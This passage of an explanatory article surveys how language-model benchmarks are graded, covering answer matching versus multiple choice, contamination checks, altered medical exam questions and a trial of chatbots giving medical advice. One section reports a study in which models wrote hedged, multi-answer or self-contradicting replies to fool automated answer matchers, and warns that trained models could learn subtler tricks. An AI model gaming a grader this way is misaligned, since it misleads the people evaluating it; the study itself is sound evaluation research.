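### The experiment on hard mathematics problems

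Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check these answers reliably, and the problems also exist in a multiple-choice version. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and measured how well each method agreed with the program. Their measure was Scott's π. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from *a*, the average share of answers that the two methods mark correct:

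chance agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

The last column below is an estimate of how often each method gave the same verdict as the program, worked out from π and the model's true accuracy of about 52%:

| Grading method | Scott's π | Same verdict as the program |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 | about 66% |
| Model judges each option separately and must get all of them right | 0.43 | about 72% |
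| DeepSeek-V3 grades the reply without the key | 0.72 | about 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the reply to the key | 0.97 | about 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the reply to the key | 0.98 | about 99% |

In about 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. It therefore picked the right option on roughly 76% of all the problems. On about 29% it picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer, and on about 5% it did the reverse. If each problem had four options, blind guessing would explain about 12 of those 29 percentage points. The model could have gotten the rest by testing the options, noticing that a result it had reached wasn't listed, or using cues in the options.

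Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, very close to the true figure, but it often counted the wrong problems as solved. A method can therefore estimate average accuracy well without reliably identifying which problems a model can solve.

The comparison favours answer matching because the matcher and the program graded the same written reply, while the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt. Small models often change their answers between attempts, so even a second written attempt wouldn't have agreed perfectly with the first. The experiment is strong evidence that small models can match answers reliably, and that this model could recognise many answers it didn't produce. But the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 overstates how much worse multiple choice is at measuring ability.

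### Human grading on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

No program can check most answers in MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies to each benchmark's questions by hand. The replies came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The graders used web searches and calculators, but they judged only whether each reply matched the answer key and did not assess the key itself.

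On both benchmarks, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grades much less. Strong models that graded replies without the answer key also did worse, and over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

When models had to write their answers instead of choosing from options, their scores fell by more than 20 points on the GPQA Diamond questions that suited written answers. The best model tested got about 60%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do much better, but the result suggests that a benchmark can look nearly solved in one format and still be difficult in another.

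Some rankings also changed when models had to write answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small OpenAI models rose, while R1 Distill Llama 70B fell on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies had trained the rising models mainly for chat. Only 126 GPQA questions were suitable, which gives a margin of nearly ±9 points around a score of 60%, so many of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The researchers' statistical test found that some changes were larger than chance would likely explain.

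Other evidence suggests that rankings can stay the same when the format changes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about a single day's news, with and without options. Accuracy was 16% to 17% lower without options, but the models ranked in the same order, whichever of three graders marked the replies. With only six models, this doesn't rule out changes in order among models with similar scores.

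### Many questions need their options

Without its options, the question "Which of the following is true of mitochondria?" has thousands of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues first had a model remove such questions from MMLU-Pro, which cut it from 12,000 questions to about 5,500. Human graders then checked a sample of 800 of the remaining questions and found that only 493 were specific enough and had a single right answer. Multiplying the two shares suggests that only about 28% of the benchmark is usable without rewriting, though this estimate is rough because the sample was balanced by subject. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions.

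*From Small to Large* removed the options from 2,576 medical exam questions, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without the options, fell from about 90% to 66%. On a medical benchmark, such a drop could be hard to tell apart from a lack of knowledge. The paper concludes that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options.

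Guessing explains a little of this drop. Correcting for it lowers the 82.3% score to 76.4%, which leaves a drop of about 25 points. But the researchers seem to have kept every question, including some that make no sense without the answer options, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a molar. Other questions ask for the best next step in treating a patient, and a reasonable reply might differ from the answer key. A fairer estimate would need doctors to select the questions with one clear answer.

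The same paper reports that the average gap between each company's larger and smaller models was 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without them. It interprets this as a sign that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones. That is true of raw scores, but correcting for guessing divides every gap by 0.75, which turns 10.1 into 13.5. Guessing alone could therefore explain why the gap widened.

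### Can a model fool the matcher?

A model might name several answers to get the matcher to accept one of them. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models write long replies, vague replies with several possible answers, and replies that began with the right answer and later contradicted it. Nearly all the matchers scored these replies lower than ordinary ones. Yes-or-no grading was also harder to game than partial credit.

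The choice of matcher still mattered. Gemma 2 2B gave far higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA Diamond, and on some groups of questions it accepted every answer. The tricks were fixed instructions, and a model trained to raise its score could learn subtler ones. The results are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that answer matching would stay reliable through years of competition between companies.

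Using a panel of graders can reduce the risk of relying on any one. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) graded written answers by a majority vote of three models, and its automatic scores agreed with people on 95% of 200 replies. Some of those replies were option letters or true-false answers, which are easier to grade. Even an error rate of a few per cent could matter when two models are one point apart, especially if the errors favour one model's style.

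### Has the model seen the question before?

A model that remembers a question can pick the key without understanding it. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination:

- **Searching the web.** If a question and its answer are online, they may well be in the training data. But a page may be newer than the model, or the developer may have filtered it out.
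- **Hiding a distractor.** A tester removes one wrong option and asks the model to supply it. In an earlier study that *From Small to Large* cites, GPT-4 reproduced the missing MMLU option exactly 57% of the time. Knowing the subject helps little here, since many other wrong options would do.
- **Comparing orders.** If a model finds a benchmark's published order more probable than shuffled ones, it has probably seen the file. This test needs access to the model's probabilities.
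- **Writing new questions.** A drop on fresh questions of the same difficulty is good evidence of memorisation, but matching the difficulty is hard.

BenchMarker uses the first method, searching Google for the stem and key and using GPT-5 to check whether the question itself appears in the results. Balepur and colleagues found that 86% of the questions it flagged were online, according to human checkers. Their figures imply that it flagged only about 56% of the questions that people could find online. It flagged 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it checked, 45% of those from MMLU and 24% of those from MMLU-Pro.

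Ten models answered 85% of the flagged MMLU questions correctly, compared with 75% of the others. If memorization explained the whole gap, it would have raised the overall MMLU score by about 4.5 points, since a little under half of the questions were flagged. The true gap could be wider, because the search must have missed many questions that belong in the flagged group.

Easier questions may also be more likely to be copied online. The human checkers found many of the questions on flashcard and tutoring sites, which have good reason to copy standard questions on common topics. A model also has more textbooks and articles to learn from on those topics, so it could do better on the flagged questions without having seen any of them.

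On eight of the 12 benchmarks, models did slightly worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. On SuperGPQA they scored 47% on flagged questions and 48% on the others, and on TruthfulQA 76% and 78%. That would be surprising if having a question online reliably raised scores, so the MMLU gap is weak evidence of memorisation.

*From Small to Large* tested for familiarity in another way, by showing models only the options and asking them to write the missing question. The two best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

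Even if memory caused that whole difference, it would add only about two points to the best models' scores (7.4 × 0.25). The models also got most of their correct answers on questions they couldn't reconstruct. But a model may remember which option is right without being able to recite the question, so the test can't rule out a larger effect. Some reconstructions may also come from inference rather than memory, because a capable model can sometimes guess a question from its options.

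### Private, fresh and rewritten questions

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against models training on them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys, which matters because audits of public benchmarks have found many errors. Even with private questions, a company could keep the ones that testers send to its model over the internet.

Benchmark makers can regularly replace questions. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, suggest working with exam boards and trivia organisations, which already write new questions constantly. *From Small to Large* recommends a dated release schedule and separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's training ended. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a medical benchmark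 that its makers can regenerate with new questions. New questions need the same expert checks as old ones, and if they are harder or easier, the change in scores can be mistaken for a change in the model's ability.

Rewriting a question takes less work. Rewording the stem doesn't help much if the answer stays the same, so it is better to change the facts in the question. If the car drives 80 km at 20 km/h and another 80 km at 80 km/h, the average is 32 km/h, and a model that remembers "40" will get it wrong. The writer also has to work out new distractors. Changing the facts is easy in calculation questions but often impossible in questions that test factual recall, such as who discovered the neutron.

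### What happens when a familiar question changes

Another test keeps the question and changes the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and replaced each key with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions after reasoning step by step:

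| Model | Original | Key replaced | Net loss, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons about the patient should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that models rely on familiar patterns.

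But the new version is also a harder task. In the original, a model only has to judge that one treatment is better than the others. In the new version, it has to rule out every remaining treatment, and medical exams usually ask for the best option available. Doctors might score lower on it too, but the study didn't test any. Models may also tend to avoid choosing "none". Replacing a distractor with the same phrase in other questions would help show whether they do.

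There is some evidence that a newer model is reluctant to choose "Unknown". *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models, including GPT-5, on medical questions after removing the images they referred to. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by five to eight points, so the models apparently ruled it out, even though it was a sensible answer without the image.

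The researchers also replaced distractors with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance level with five options, so it had apparently been using some link between the question and its original options. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy, so GPT-5 seems to have used the medical information when it was available.

The models Bedi and colleagues tested are now old, and scores fell least for the two trained to reason. Current models' scores would probably fall less than GPT-4o's did. The test is still useful for checking a new model, but a drop is better evidence of a weakness if experts' scores don't also drop on the same changed test.

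### From exam scores to helping people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's medical knowledge helps the people who use it. In a randomised trial, 1,298 UK adults each read a description of a patient, named the conditions that might be responsible, and decided what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly web searches.

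When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, down from 95% when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants also often failed to choose the right suggestion, because the models offered about two conditions per conversation and only a third of these were relevant. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek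 emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same medical conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on these while the people using it scored below 20%, and the two scores were largely uncorrelated. The lack of correlation is less convincing than the size of the gap, because some conditions had very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, so its exam score was mostly noise.

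The trial is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee useful advice. It isn't evidence that the exam questions were bad, since the models also did well on the new written descriptions. The exam measured knowledge, while the trial also depended on asking for missing details and explaining the answer. The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024.

Newer models have more medical knowledge. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for four models on Japan's medical licensing exam. But the main problem in the trial wasn't lack of knowledge, so higher exam scores alone wouldn't solve it. Newer models may be better at questioning patients, but only a similar trial could establish that.

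Models can also struggle with parts of a doctor's work even when no patient is involved. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reports that 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for.

### Should benchmark makers keep the format?

Chandak and colleagues want benchmarks to move to answer matching. They argue that people mostly ask models to write things, which multiple choice doesn't test. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that only about 7% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare answers. By contrast, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. Training a small model on the options alone has also shown that they can give away the correct answer, and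 good distractors take experts a long time to write.

Supporters of multiple choice can reply that its grading is almost free of error, and that anyone can regrade the same answers years later and get the same marks. A matcher can misjudge an unusual answer, and a company may withdraw or change the model behind it. Testers can reduce the risk of withdrawal or change by storing an open matcher, and Chandak and colleagues found that rankings were stable across three matchers. But they didn't test deliberate cheating, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model scoring high only on answer matching would raise suspicion.

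Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it seems. Across 17 models, answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice to run, or less, because models write longer replies when they have options to consider. The main work is preparing the questions. The two graders each spent about five minutes per GPQA Diamond question, or roughly 17 hours on the whole set, just to sort the questions and grade four replies to each.

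Answer options can also show how detailed an answer should be, and they make it possible to ask questions about law or history that would otherwise have many defensible answers. Without these questions, a benchmark would mostly test science and calculation. Some real tasks also resemble multiple choice, such as choosing the best of several drafts or search results.

Multiple-choice scores can also predict results in other formats. The news study found the same ranking with and without options, and the models that did best on the medical questions with options were generally among the best without them. The format may make little difference to someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one. It matters more for comparing models with similar scores, and for estimating how often a model will be right without options.

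The best compromise is to publish both a multiple-choice score and an answer-matching score for the same questions. To do this, benchmark makers can write each stem so that an expert could answer it without the options. Where a question only works with options, they can ask the model to explain its choice, as Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose. Explanations are harder to grade, but they can reveal a right choice made for a wrong reason. Neither format fixes a wrong answer key, so expert disagreement limits how high a meaningful score can be in both.

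### Which claims a good score supports

Suppose a model scores 90% on a large physics set whose keys experts have checked, whose options give little away and whose questions are new:

| Claim | Support from the score |
|---|---|
| It can pick the right answer to similar physics questions | Strong |
| It knows more physics than a model that scores 60% on the same set | Strong |
| It is better than a model that scores 89% | Weak, unless the set is very large |
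| It would write the right answer 90% of the time without options | Weak, since written scores are usually lower |
| It can solve problems that differ from those in the set | Moderate if the questions vary widely, otherwise weak |
| It would help a student or an engineer | Weak without a trial involving those users |
| It understands physics | Partial, and stronger if it also produces answers and copes with altered questions |

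If the questions have been online for years, even the first two claims need checking on new questions. A low score is also easy to misread, because a model can fail through a wrong answer key, a refusal or an unclear question. If the model also fails to write the answer when an expert asks the question clearly, this is much stronger evidence that it lacks the knowledge.
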